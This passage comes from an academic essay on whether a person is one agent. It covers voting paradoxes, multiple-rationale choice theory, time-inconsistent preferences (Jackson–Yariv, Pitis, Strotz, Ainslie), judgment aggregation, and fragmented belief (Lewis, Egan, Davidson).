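McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. To make x beat y without affecting any other comparison, we add two voters. The first ranks x first, y second and the other options below them in some order. The second ranks those other options in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. We can build any cycle by adding two such voters for each preference in it. An observer who may invent as many parts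 as he likes can therefore always explain a person's pairwise preferences by majority rule.

Even fewer parts are needed if they can take turns. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proved in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002) that at most *n* − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among *n* options. Each choice only has to be the best available option according to one of the rankings. For the woman's three jobs, two rankings are enough:

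| Jobs on offer | Her choice | Ranking that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | ABC |
| B and C | B | ABC |
| A and C | C | CBA |
| A, B and C | A | ABC |

The same method works for any number of options. It starts with an option that the person does not choose when everything is on offer, such as B here. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and B second. Whenever she chooses something other than B, the ranking with that option on top explains her choice. Whenever she chooses B, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option on top explains her choice.

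There are 24 possible ways to choose one job from each of these four menus. A single ranking can explain only six of them, while two rankings can explain all 24. The woman's choices therefore rule out a single fixed ranking, but they do not show that she has two parts. The two-ranking explanation also leaves out why she uses the second ranking to compare A with C.

Ambrus and Rozen examine stricter models, in which all the selves contribute to every choice through a fixed rule. The rule can depend on which options are on offer. For example, the woman might rescale each wish's scores to run from 0 to 10 over the jobs on offer, then add them up. With the scores that made A win by 18 points to 16 and 13, this rule produces all four choices in the table. When only two jobs are on offer, each wish's scores become 10 for one job and 0 for the other, so the rule amounts to majority voting.

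An observer who knew that the woman followed this rule could infer from her cycle that she had at least three parts. If she had only two and they disagreed about a pair of jobs, each would give 10 points to a different job, and the jobs would tie. She could therefore prefer A to B only if neither part preferred B to A, and the same holds for the other two preferences in the cycle. But a part that never opposed any of these preferences would have to rank all three jobs equally, so neither part would have any preference to contribute. If the number of parts is unlimited, though, even a model with a fixed rule typically fits any choices.

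Some cycles need no conflict at all. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy found that people give more weight to information they have about both options than to information they have about only one. Suppose that someone has to compare three students with these grades:

| Student | English | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | no grade |
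| Y | B | no grade | A |
| Z | no grade | A | B |

If he compares each pair of students mainly on the subject in which he knows both their grades, he prefers X to Y for English, Y to Z for history, and Z to X for mathematics. One could treat the three subjects as parts that each rank a single pair, like some of the identities in Binder's model. But the cycle may come from the missing grades and might disappear if he learned them.

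### Testing Arrow's conditions through choices

A real cycle shows that the woman's overall preference is not an ordering. One of Arrow's conditions then fails, so his theorem gives no reason to expect a dictator among her parts. The absence of a cycle is less informative, because she may have a dictator, use Borda's method, compare the strengths of her wishes, or never have faced a profile in which her rule produces a cycle.

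To find out which of these is true, a researcher needs to know how the parts rank the options without inferring it from the person's choices. May's experiment is better suited to this than many later ones because his descriptions show how the partners rank on intelligence, looks and wealth, provided the students preferred more of each. But he used only one profile, and Arrow's conditions concern what would happen under other profiles.

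A researcher could extend May's experiment by varying the descriptions of the partners. Without ties, each criterion can rank three partners in six ways, so three criteria give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. One participant could rank the partners overall in each profile, which is manageable compared with the 818 choices that Regenwetter and colleagues asked for. The results would show whether she ever ranks one partner above another who is better on all three criteria, and whether her overall ranking always follows the same criterion. They would not cover parts of her mind that the researcher left out, such as a wish for someone kind.

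Testing independence requires more care. Suppose the researcher makes partner B poorer, so that the ranking by wealth changes from ABC to ACB. A participant who previously preferred B to A may now prefer A, although the ranking of those two is unchanged on every criterion. She may be considering only rankings and violating Arrow's condition, or she may be responding to A's larger lead in wealth, in which case she is comparing strengths.

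A researcher can distinguish between these explanations by changing only partner C. A and B keep May's descriptions, and C starts out less intelligent, less good-looking and poorer than both. Borda's method gives two points for first place and one for second on each trait, so A beats B by five points to four. If C's looks then improve until they fall between A's and B's, A and B tie at four points each. A participant who uses Borda's method would stop preferring A to B, but someone who adds up fixed strengths would compare them as before, because neither A nor B has changed.

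## Whether a person is one agent over time

The advisor who ranks three meeting places differently on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays is clearly one agent, because a lasting wish for a short walk explains all three rankings. Other changes in preference have no such explanation. A woman may plan on Sunday to start work early on Monday and then stay in bed, although she has learned nothing new about either. The philosopher and economist Don Ross argues that someone whose preferences change like this is several agents in succession.

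### Ross's argument

In *The Economic Agent*, Ross starts from the way economists use the word "agent". The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had in mind a human being who feels satisfaction. By the 1940s, Samuelson and others had removed everything human from the theory, leaving only a consistent ranking, expressed as a utility function. An agent became anything with such a function. Economists treat firms, households and whole countries as agents. Ross also counts starfish, which have no brains but hunt prey and flee predators sensibly.

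General equilibrium theory, which studies how all the markets in an economy can balance at once, assumes that its agents never change how they rank the possible states of the world. Ross infers that if an agent is identified only by its utility function, then a new utility function means a new agent.

People's preferences change. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, Ross (2006) concludes from decades of experiments that a human being behaves like any particular economic agent only for short periods. An insect comes much closer to being a single agent for life, and Ross thinks people resemble countries more than insects. When a country's trade policy is inconsistent, economists look for the lobbies and politicians behind it. Ross likewise treats an inconsistent person as a succession of agents or as a community of agents who bargain with one another.

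He describes the self as a story that a person tells about herself with help from the people around her, but he does not conclude that it is an illusion. The story makes her easier to predict. People avoid relying on anyone too unstable, and they reward one another for staying in character and punish one another for breaking it. On this account, whatever unity a person has comes largely from her dealings with other people.

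The inference from a new utility function to a new agent is questionable, because one function can cover changing preferences if "a meal when hungry" and "a meal when full" count as different options. Ross also tolerates limited contradictions, and would stop treating something as an agent only if its behaviour as a whole were contradictory. His conclusion about people therefore depends on how often their preferences reverse in ways that no lasting preference explains.

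### Evidence that preferences reverse

Economists usually describe patience by a discount factor. To a woman with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if she has to wait a year for it and 8.1 if she has to wait two. If her discount factor is constant, she never reverses a choice between two rewards with fixed dates merely because time has passed, since each year that passes raises the value of both in the same proportion. But if she is most impatient about the immediate future, she may prefer the larger, later reward while both are far off and the smaller, earlier one when it is close.

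In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested this with tedious work. Participants divided tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. The second time, they assigned about 9% fewer tasks to the first date on average. When the researchers offered them a free way to bind themselves to their advance plans, 59% accepted.

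Experiments with money have found less reversal. A companion experiment by the same researchers found very little, and Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe the evidence about individuals as mixed and explain why money is a poor test. A woman who chooses to receive $20 next month instead of today can still buy lunch today from her savings, so her choice may reflect the interest she could earn rather than her patience. She may also be unsure how much she will need the money in a month.

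Choices can also change for reasons other than a bias towards the present. In *Time Consistency* (2015), Yoram Halevy offered people a choice between money at once and more money a week later, and then the same choice with both payments delayed by four weeks. After four weeks, he let them choose again. About half the participants were consistent over time, though about a quarter of that group had treated the near and distant choices differently at the start. About half of the inconsistent participants had initially treated the two choices alike, so they changed their minds without having shown any special impatience about the present.

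Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. They may have overestimated how often they would go, or hoped that paying nothing extra per visit would encourage them to go.

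In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues found another kind of reversal in brokerage records and experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses. In practice, they stopped early after gains and kept taking risks after losses. More people accepted a risk when the researchers let them commit to their original plan.

So people do depart from their plans, and some who know this about themselves want to be held to those plans. But a participant who moves 9% of her tasks has kept most of her plan. On a strict reading of Ross's definition, moving those few lines of Greek letters makes her a new agent. If we allow for limited contradictions, as Ross does, reversals of this size are not enough to show that she is more than one agent.

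### Combining patience with impatience

A person's choices can reverse even if the preferences of each of her parts stay the same. Suppose that a woman has a patient part with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient part with a factor of 0.5. Their scales are comparable, and she weights them equally. She can have a reward worth 10 in one year or one worth 14 in two years.

| | Value of the 10 | Value of the 14 |
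|---|---|---|
| At the start: patient part | 9 | 11.34 |
| At the start: impatient part | 5 | 3.5 |
| At the start: average | 7 | 7.42 |
| A year later: patient part | 10 | 12.6 |
| A year later: impatient part | 10 | 7 |
| A year later: average | 10 | 9.8 |

At the start she plans to wait for the 14, but a year later she takes the 10. The patient part favours the 14 throughout and the impatient part favours the 10, but the strength of their preferences changes. Over the year, the patient part's preference grows only from 2.34 to 2.6 points, while the impatient part's doubles from 1.5 to 3.

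Jackson and Yariv proved that adding up the parts' values always produces a bias towards the present if each part has a constant discount factor, at least two parts with positive weights have different factors, and all the parts get the same satisfaction from the same reward at the moment it arrives. If a person had many parts, with factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward would lose half its value if it were delayed by one year, two-thirds if delayed by two and three-quarters if delayed by three. This is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern that psychologists and economists often use to describe impulsive choices.

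The woman could avoid the reversal by using the average factor, 0.7, for every year. At the start, the 10 would be worth 7 and the 14 would be worth 6.86, so she would plan to take the 10 and would later take it. For choices between single rewards, using an average factor like this always gives consistent choices, and when the parts agree, it gives the choice they all prefer.

It fails when an option affects several years. Suppose she can gain 48 now, lose 140 in a year and gain 100 in two years, and that each unit matters equally to her however many she has. For the patient part, this is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3. For the impatient part, it is worth 48 − 70 + 25, which is also 3. But with a discount factor of 0.7, it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so she turns down an offer that both parts want. This violates the Pareto condition.

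Jackson and Yariv's main theorem shows that no other fixed factor or method of combination solves the problem. It makes these assumptions:

- All the parts evaluate the same stream of consumption over several periods.
- Each part adds up its satisfaction in every period, discounted by its own constant factor.
- The person has an overall utility function, which changes smoothly as consumption changes.
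- The person's overall preference meets the Pareto condition.
- The person is time consistent. In Jackson and Yariv's sense, this means that her ranking of two streams does not change if both start a period later, after the same first period, and that it does not depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.

If no two parts share a discount factor, these assumptions imply that one part is a dictator. The proof shows that the person's overall factor must equal that of one of her parts. If it were higher than all of theirs, she would sometimes wait for a larger reward when every part wanted a smaller one sooner. If it were lower than all of theirs, she would sometimes take the smaller reward when every part wanted to wait. If it fell between their factors without equaling any of them, she would refuse some offer like the one above, with gains at both ends and a loss in the middle,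 that every part wanted. A similar argument shows that she must also share the tastes of the part whose factor she has.

Unlike Arrow, Jackson and Yariv let the person use the strengths of her parts' preferences, and they don't assume Arrow's independence condition. So comparability doesn't avoid their result, though it can avoid Arrow's. But their dictator, like those in the single-profile theorems, is weaker than Arrow's, because a different part may be the dictator in another profile.

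If the woman counts her parts' votes instead of adding their values, her preferences can form a cycle even when the parts differ only in patience. Suppose three parts have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and she can keep a steady income or change it in one of two ways.

| Plan | Change this year | Change next year | Change the year after | Value to the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
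| Q | +1 | −6 | +6 | 1, −0.5, 1 |
| R | +2 | −6 | +3 | 2, −0.25, −1 |

The first part ranks the plans RQP, the second PRQ and the third QPR, which is Condorcet's pattern. Jackson and Yariv proved that if there are at least three parts and no majority of them shares a discount factor, majority rule produces cycles over some streams.

They also tested how people combine different degrees of patience. Each participant chose between streams of payments for other people, in which blue, red and grey tokens stood for three dates. For someone with an assigned discount factor of 0.9, for example, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. No one had to wait, so the participants' own impatience could not affect the results. Three-quarters of them still showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. The experiment shows that adding up other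 people's interests can produce the bias, but it does not show that the participants' own minds contain parts with different discount factors.

Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, conclude that a decision-maker with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this treats distinct properties as the same. One is keeping to a plan, so that what was best at the start remains best later. Another is time invariance, which means valuing the future in the same way every year. A group, or a person with several parts, can keep to its plans if it gives up time invariance. The woman would then have to treat the choice between 10 now and 14 in a year differently depending on whether she had been waiting for it.

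### Weights that depend on the past

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves his own impossibility result for combining objectives whose discount factors differ. The result also covers choices under risk. He avoids the impossibility by letting the weights on the objectives depend on the past. The combined reward is then non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on what came before as well as on the present situation and action.

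His example is a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. The procrastinator adds up the two values for each plan.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow he faces the same choice with the same values, so he plays again. If this continues, he plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

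Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 2.68, so the procrastinator starts work.

Under the same rule, the woman keeps to her plan. Her two parts start with weights of 0.5 each, which become 0.45 and 0.25 after a year. The 10 is then worth 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. The 14 is worth 12.6 to the patient part and 7 to the impatient one, so its weighted value is 12.6 × 0.45 + 7 × 0.25 = 7.42. Both totals are the same as at the start, and the 14 is still worth more, so she waits.

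A drawback of this consistency is that, after ten years, the patient part counts for more than 350 times as much as the impatient one, although they began as equals. Pitis also worries that the preferences a person has at the start will decide everything afterwards, and sees no reason why later generations, or later selves, should be bound by them.

He therefore suggests a compromise in which each day's weights are partly inherited and partly fresh. In one simulation, a procrastinator gradually comes to value a day of play, but no more than once in ten days. With entirely fresh weights, the procrastinator plays for five days before settling into playing every tenth day, a plan worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. With 90% of the weight inherited, he plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. With fully inherited weights,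 the plan is worth 3.2, but he never plays again, even though his preferences have changed.

### Selves at different times as voters

The patient and impatient parts exist at the same time and choose together. Jackson and Yariv distinguish this from a conflict between a person's present and future selves, who might also seem to be voters in Arrow's sense. Pettigrew (2018) treats them as voters in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. In his example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values making her own decisions, so police work would frustrate her. But it would probably make her value conformity more, and being a police officer would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

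Pettigrew thinks no single self should be a dictator. If Aneri's present self always prevailed, she could not give her future values any weight. He is less persuaded by Arrow's independence condition, because Borda's method, which violates it, gives a rough indication of how strong each preference is. He proposes taking a weighted average of the selves' utilities, which requires their scales to be comparable.

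Arrow assumed a fixed set of voters, whereas a person's decisions can determine which of her future selves will exist. If Aneri joins the conservation service, the self who would have come to love police work will never exist. Pettigrew discusses a similar case, in which two future selves are possible, and averages over them, weighting each by its probability.

Selves at different times also act in sequence, so an earlier self can restrict what a later one does, and the later one can sometimes undo what the earlier one did. The woman's present self wants to wait for the 14, and next year's self wants the 10. If the present self can sign a binding contract, she waits, and if not, she takes the 10. The two selves' rankings are the same in both cases, so the rankings alone don't determine the result, which makes the situation more like a game than a vote.

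In 1956, Robert Strotz described two ways to play such a game. A person can bind herself in advance, or she can choose the best plan among those that her later selves will actually follow. Suppose somebody offers the woman 7.2 now for her right to choose between the 10 and the 14. If she believes she will wait, she refuses, because the 14 is worth 7.42 to her. But if she foresees she will take the 10, which is worth only 7 now, she accepts. Binding herself to wait would be better still if it cost her less than 0.22.

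The economist Thomas Schelling collected everyday examples of the first method, such as putting the alarm clock across the room so that one has to get up to turn it off. A self can also influence a later self by changing what the later self will want. Pettigrew notes that a self who wanted to join the police might cultivate a dislike of the alternatives.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people can sometimes manage without such devices by treating today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the woman is about to take the 10 and knows she will face the same choice again next year. If she considers only today's choice, she prefers the 10, because waiting is worth 9.8. But if she expects to do next year whatever she does now, she compares taking the 10 twice, which is worth 10 + 7 = 17, with waiting twice, which is worth 9.8 + 7.42 = 17.22, and so she waits. This works only if she believes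 that giving in today would make her give in next year. Ainslie compared the relation between successive selves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates only while he expects the other to do so.

To save the comparison with voting, one could write the order of moves into the aggregation rule, but this would make a self that can bind all later ones a dictator over whatever it binds. The ban on dictators would then not hold for people who can make binding commitments. Arrow's framework better fits Pettigrew's question of what Aneri should consider when she decides now, because her other selves do not act in that decision and she only imagines what they would prefer.

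### Why a new preference need not make a new agent

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that each person has to be one agent because they have to act. She is replying to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard is willing to grant this, because she thinks the unity of an agent has a practical basis. If the two halves of a person's brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs, the halves of the body would try to do different things. Because the halves of the brain share one body, they have to reach some agreement.

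The same need extends over time, because most of what matters to people, such as a career or a friendship, takes time. Korsgaard adds that even a trivial action takes a person some way into the future, so the idea of a "merely present self" with interests of its own has no clear meaning. On her view, when the woman chooses a career, she already identifies with the person who will pursue it, so her present self is not a separate party that needs a reason to cooperate with next year's self.

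Korsgaard and Ross both compare a person to a country but draw opposite conclusions. Ross takes the comparison to show how far people are from being single agents. Korsgaard distinguishes a nation, which is a group with a shared history, from a state, which has procedures for settling conflicts and planning ahead. On her view, a nation can become an agent by making itself into a state, even though its citizens disagree. Ross requires an agent to have a stable utility function, whereas Korsgaard requires a way of reaching decisions that count as the agent's own. A state that reverses its trade policy after an election is therefore an agent by Korsgaard's test but not by Ross's.

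However, a person who has to act as one agent can still abandon her plans. When the woman takes the 10, her body moves in one direction and she has no doubt about what to do, even though she had planned to wait. Korsgaard gives her a reason to think of herself as the same agent who made that plan, but Ross's economic models depend only on whether her preferences fit one utility function, and Korsgaard's reason does not make them fit.

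The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans a larger role. People have limited time and attention, so they settle some questions in advance and base later decisions on the answers. *Rational Planning Agency* defends norms that require plans to be consistent, include the necessary means and be reasonably stable. Bratman thinks the usefulness of planning does not fully explain why a person should keep to a particular plan, so he also appeals to self-governance, both at a given moment and over time. He distinguishes this from mere self-management. Ulysses manages his later self when he has himself tied to the mast to hear the sirens safely, but he does not govern himself while the ropes hold him.

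On this account, the woman can change many of her preferences and remain one agent, as long as her plans still guide her. Her earlier decision to wait still matters a year later, much as the past matters in Pitis's weights. But a critic can ask why it should matter once she sincerely thinks the 10 is better. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts Bratman's argument for coherence at a single time but doubts that self-governance over time can support similar norms of stability.

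The theory of team reasoning offers another answer. According to *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, standard decision theory suggests that people will always give in to temptation, which makes self-control a puzzle. *Guard against temptation* distinguishes what seems best to the self at one moment from what is best for the person over time, and argues that the momentary self can identify with the whole person. The woman would then ask "What should I do over these two years?" instead of "What do I want now?", much as a footballer passes to a better-placed teammate because he is thinking about what the team should do. This explains how she could resist the 10, but not why she sometimes fails to see the choice this way.

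Pettigrew allows a person's values to change much more. One of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician and now cares only about physics, but he still regards her as deciding on behalf of all her selves. According to *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put her where she is. Giving them weight does not ensure that she will keep to her plans. If each year's self sets the weights afresh, she may plan to wait and then take the 10, as before.

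The strength of these replies depends on which of a person's concerns last through the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* distinguishes people whose choices serve their lasting concerns badly from people too fragmented over time to have such concerns. The gym members who paid for visits they never made seem to belong to the first group, since many of them presumably still wanted to be fit. We can call their behaviour a failure only because we treat the person who joined and the person who stayed at home as one agent. If they were two agents with different aims, the first would have bought the second an unwanted membership, but neither would have failed.

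## Whether one agent can hold contradictory beliefs

A person whose attitudes are inconsistent because of the way she combines her parts may still be a single agent. Similarly, if a historian dates a treaty to 1648 in one chapter and to 1658 in another, we conclude that she made a mistake, not that two historians wrote the book. This reply to Arrow-style arguments is easiest to test on beliefs, because a theorem much like Arrow's shows how consistent sources can lead a person into contradiction, and philosophers have described in detail how people act on contradictory beliefs.

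### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the woman with three job offers wonders whether employer A would promote her. She has three sources of information: her memory of the firm's annual report, her impression from the interview, and her experience of similar firms.

| Source | The firm is expanding (p) | If it is expanding, she will be promoted (if p then q) | She will be promoted (q) |
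|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the report | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Impression from the interview | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Experience of similar firms | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

"If p then q" counts as false here only when p is true and q is false, so each source is consistent. But if the woman follows the majority on each proposition, she believes that the firm is expanding, that she will be promoted if it is, and that she will not be promoted.

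List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate the problem with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two judges find that there was a valid contract and two find that the defendant's conduct was a breach, but only one judge finds both. A majority therefore accepts each condition for liability, but two of the three judges find him not liable.

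In 2002 List and Pettit had proved that other voting methods do not avoid the problem. Their theorem assumes that each source's judgments are consistent, complete (it accepts every proposition or its negation) and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). They showed that no rule can always give overall judgments with the same three properties while meeting these conditions:

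- Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every combination of judgments that the sources could make.
- Anonymity: all sources count equally, so exchanging their judgments does not change the result.
- Systematicity: whether the person accepts a proposition depends only on which sources accept it, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies when there are at least two sources and the propositions include two independent ones, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. A similar argument works for the propositions in the table. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the woman accepts a proposition can depend only on how many sources accept it. Two sources accept p, two accept "if p then q", and two accept "not q", so she must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If she accepts none, completeness requires her to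 accept "not p" and deny "if p then q", which is also a contradiction because "if p then q" is false only when p is true.

The same argument works for any larger odd number of sources if we add pairs whose members disagree about all three propositions. With an even number, half can accept p while the other half reject it. In that case she must accept both p and "not p", or neither.

### How this theorem differs from Arrow's

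List and Pettit show that neither theorem is a simple consequence of the other. We can rewrite a ranking as a set of judgments such as "A is better than B", and Condorcet's cycle then becomes a case of inconsistent majority judgments. The reverse translation works less well, because a source's judgments show which combination of propositions it accepts but not how it would rank the combinations it rejects.

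List and Pettit's conditions also differ from Arrow's. List and Pettit do not need a Pareto condition, but their anonymity condition is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators. Their systematicity condition is stronger than his independence condition, because it requires treating every proposition the same way, much as neutrality does for pairs of options.

Anonymity is hard to defend within one person, since the woman has no duty to treat her sources equally. But giving them unequal weights does not solve the problem. Say she accepts any proposition supported by both her memory and her impression, or by both her memory and her experience. If the first pair supports one proposition and the second pair supports another, she accepts both and therefore their conjunction, although only her memory supports the conjunction. By systematicity, she must then accept any proposition her memory supports.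 As in Arrow's proof, repeating this step leaves one source that determines which propositions she accepts.

She can avoid the contradiction by giving up systematicity. For example, she could let the majority decide p and "if p then q", and then infer q. She would then expect a promotion although two of her three sources deny that she will get one. If she lets the majority decide p and q first, she has to reject "if p then q", and if she starts with "if p then q" and q, she has to reject p. As List and Pettit point out, the outcome depends on which propositions have priority. She could instead accept only what all her sources accept, but she would then have no opinion about any of the three propositions.

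List and Pettit, drawing on work by Donald Saari, explain why counting sources separately for each proposition can produce an inconsistent result. The totals in the table would be the same if two sources accepted p and "if p then q" but rejected q, while the third did the reverse. Each source would then contradict itself. A rule that uses only the totals gives the same result in this case as in the original one, so it is not surprising that it fails to preserve consistency.

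### One reasoner with conflicting rules

In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (1991), the computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman found a closer counterpart to Arrow's theorem. They consider a single reasoner that uses default rules, whose conclusions further information might overturn. In a well-known example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, but Richard Nixon was both. A more specific rule usually takes precedence over a more general one, but here neither rule is more specific.

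Doyle and Wellman treat each rule as a ranking of the reasoner's possible states of belief. For a reasoner who knows that Nixon was a Quaker, the Quaker rule ranks believing that he was a pacifist above believing that he was not, and ranks having no opinion last. The Republican rule reverses the first two. The rules correspond to Arrow's voters, and the states of belief correspond to his options.

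Doyle and Wellman construct six default rules that rank the same three groups of belief states in all six possible orders. This answers the objection that unrestricted domain fails because default rules produce only a few special kinds of rankings. They also prove a version of the theorem for rankings that leave some pairs of states uncompared. This version requires the reasoner to compare two states whenever at least one of its criteria does, although the reasoner may treat them as equally good.

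The remaining solution is to put the rules in a fixed order of priority, so that lower rules only break ties. Doyle and Wellman consider this too rigid, partly because the designer has to find the right place in the order for each new rule.

Doyle and Wellman are more cautious about human minds, and draw no general conclusion about whether a society of mental agents can be rational as a whole. They write that their results appear to explain why a mind made of many agents, like the one Minsky describes, has inconsistent beliefs and preferences. But the agents' preferences might have comparable strengths, and a mind might work well enough without being able to handle every possible combination of preferences.

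### The preface paradox

Some contradictions seem reasonable even when nothing has gone wrong in combining sources. The logician David Makinson described one in 1965, and *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (Lai, 2025) gives a version of it. Anna has written a history book and, after years of research, believes every claim in it. She also knows that she is fallible, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. Each of her beliefs seems rational, but they cannot all be true.

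Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and Anna is 99.9% sure of each. The probability that all are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so she should be about 63% sure that the book contains an error. She can confidently tell a student when the Berlin Wall fell and still ask readers to send her corrections, because neither action requires her to assume that the whole book is correct.

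These probabilities are consistent, so Anna's behaviour doesn't require a divided mind. The contradiction appears only when we describe her as simply believing each claim and also believing that one of them is false. If she can believe a claim while slightly doubting it, her small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt that all of them are true.

Lai instead argues that an ordinary person's beliefs are fragmented, so Anna does not have all the claims in mind when she considers the book as a whole. In his view, the requirement that all of a person's beliefs be consistent assumes that they form a single system, so it does not apply to her. He argues that a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power would not need the preface. Similarly, if a book made only two claims and its author remembered both and her reasons for them, it would be absurd for her to add that one of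 them was false.

But probabilities explain this comparison equally well. With two claims that are each 99.9% certain, the chance of an error is only about 0.2%. An author with a perfect memory might also rely on an archive with a few forgeries, and she could remember every document without knowing which were forged. Fragmentation may be common, but the preface paradox is not strong evidence for it.

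### Lewis in Princeton

Fragmentation explains other contradictions better. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every proposition. Yet Lewis did not believe everything, or even the conjunction of his three beliefs. He explained that his beliefs were stored or used in overlapping fragments, each of them consistent. One contained his belief about the street, another his belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and he did not reason from all three beliefs together. When he finally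 did, he changed his mind and concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. On Nassau Street he points across the road to show which way is north, but on the train he points along the tracks. To get from the street to the railway he walks at right angles to the street, which works because the two are parallel. His two answers about north are each wrong by about 45 degrees, in opposite directions, but in each place he has a definite view and acts on it.

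One could also describe Lewis as having a single, inconsistent set of beliefs, but Egan objects that this does not explain his behaviour. It is unclear how anyone would act on the belief that Princeton has an impossible layout, and Lewis did not hesitate at every corner or choose directions at random. He behaved like someone with one consistent map in some places and a different consistent map elsewhere. Egan borrows a metaphor from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who compares a person's beliefs to an atlas from which she selects a map.

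Two fragments can guide a person's behavior simultaneously. In an example that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, Ron is an excellent chess player who gives terrible advice about chess. He can play well and advise badly at the same time, so a fragmentation theorist has to say which tasks each fragment guides as well as when. But doing both at once doesn't seem enough to make Ron two agents.

A mind can be fragmented without holding contradictory beliefs. One of Egan's friends was watching a film at home when a power cut turned off the television. He went upstairs to check his email on the computer, and was embarrassed when it would not start. He knew the computer needed electricity, but he did not use this knowledge when he decided to go upstairs. If we assume that all his beliefs guide all his actions, we cannot explain both the trip upstairs and the embarrassment.

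### Why fragments might be useful, and when they explain too much

*Seeing and believing*, an earlier paper by Egan, disputes the idea that people would be better off without fragmentation. If people cannot help forming some beliefs in an unreliable way, those beliefs do less damage when they guide only a few actions and don't mix with their other beliefs. Fragmentation can also save effort. A person driving through Baltimore needs her beliefs about Baltimore's streets and can ignore what she knows about New Brunswick.

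However, the theory becomes trivial if we can add a new fragment for every action, because it could then explain any behaviour, just as an unlimited number of selves can explain almost any pattern of choices. Egan thinks we urgently need limits on how finely we may divide a person's beliefs.

One limit might come from how the mind stores information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, question the usual picture of beliefs as a single connected web, and Egan reads them as requiring that fragments correspond to something in a person's system of representation. Another limit is that each fragment should explain several things. Lewis's railway fragment would be more convincing if it explained both where he pointed when asked for north and where he expected to see the sunset from the train. If we needed a separate fragment for each answer, we would only be listing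 his answers.

### Davidson's divided mind

In Lewis's example, the contradictory beliefs coexist because he doesn't bring them together. The philosopher Donald Davidson was more interested in cases where something in the person's mind keeps the beliefs apart. Suppose that the woman has good evidence that her employer will dismiss her, but her wish to feel secure makes her believe that her job is safe. The wish is no reason to think that this belief is true. If she also still believes that she will be dismissed, she has contradictory beliefs.

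Marcia Cavell explains Davidson's solution in her introduction to *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a collection of his essays. He distinguished believing a contradiction from believing each of two contradictory propositions separately. The woman believes that her job is safe and also believes that it is not, but she does not believe "my job is safe and it is not safe". Her mind contains partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories, and a desire in one structure can cause a belief in another without being a reason for it. Each structure is consistent enough to guide action. One may lead her to turn down other jobs, for example, while the other leads her to avoid opening letters from her employer.

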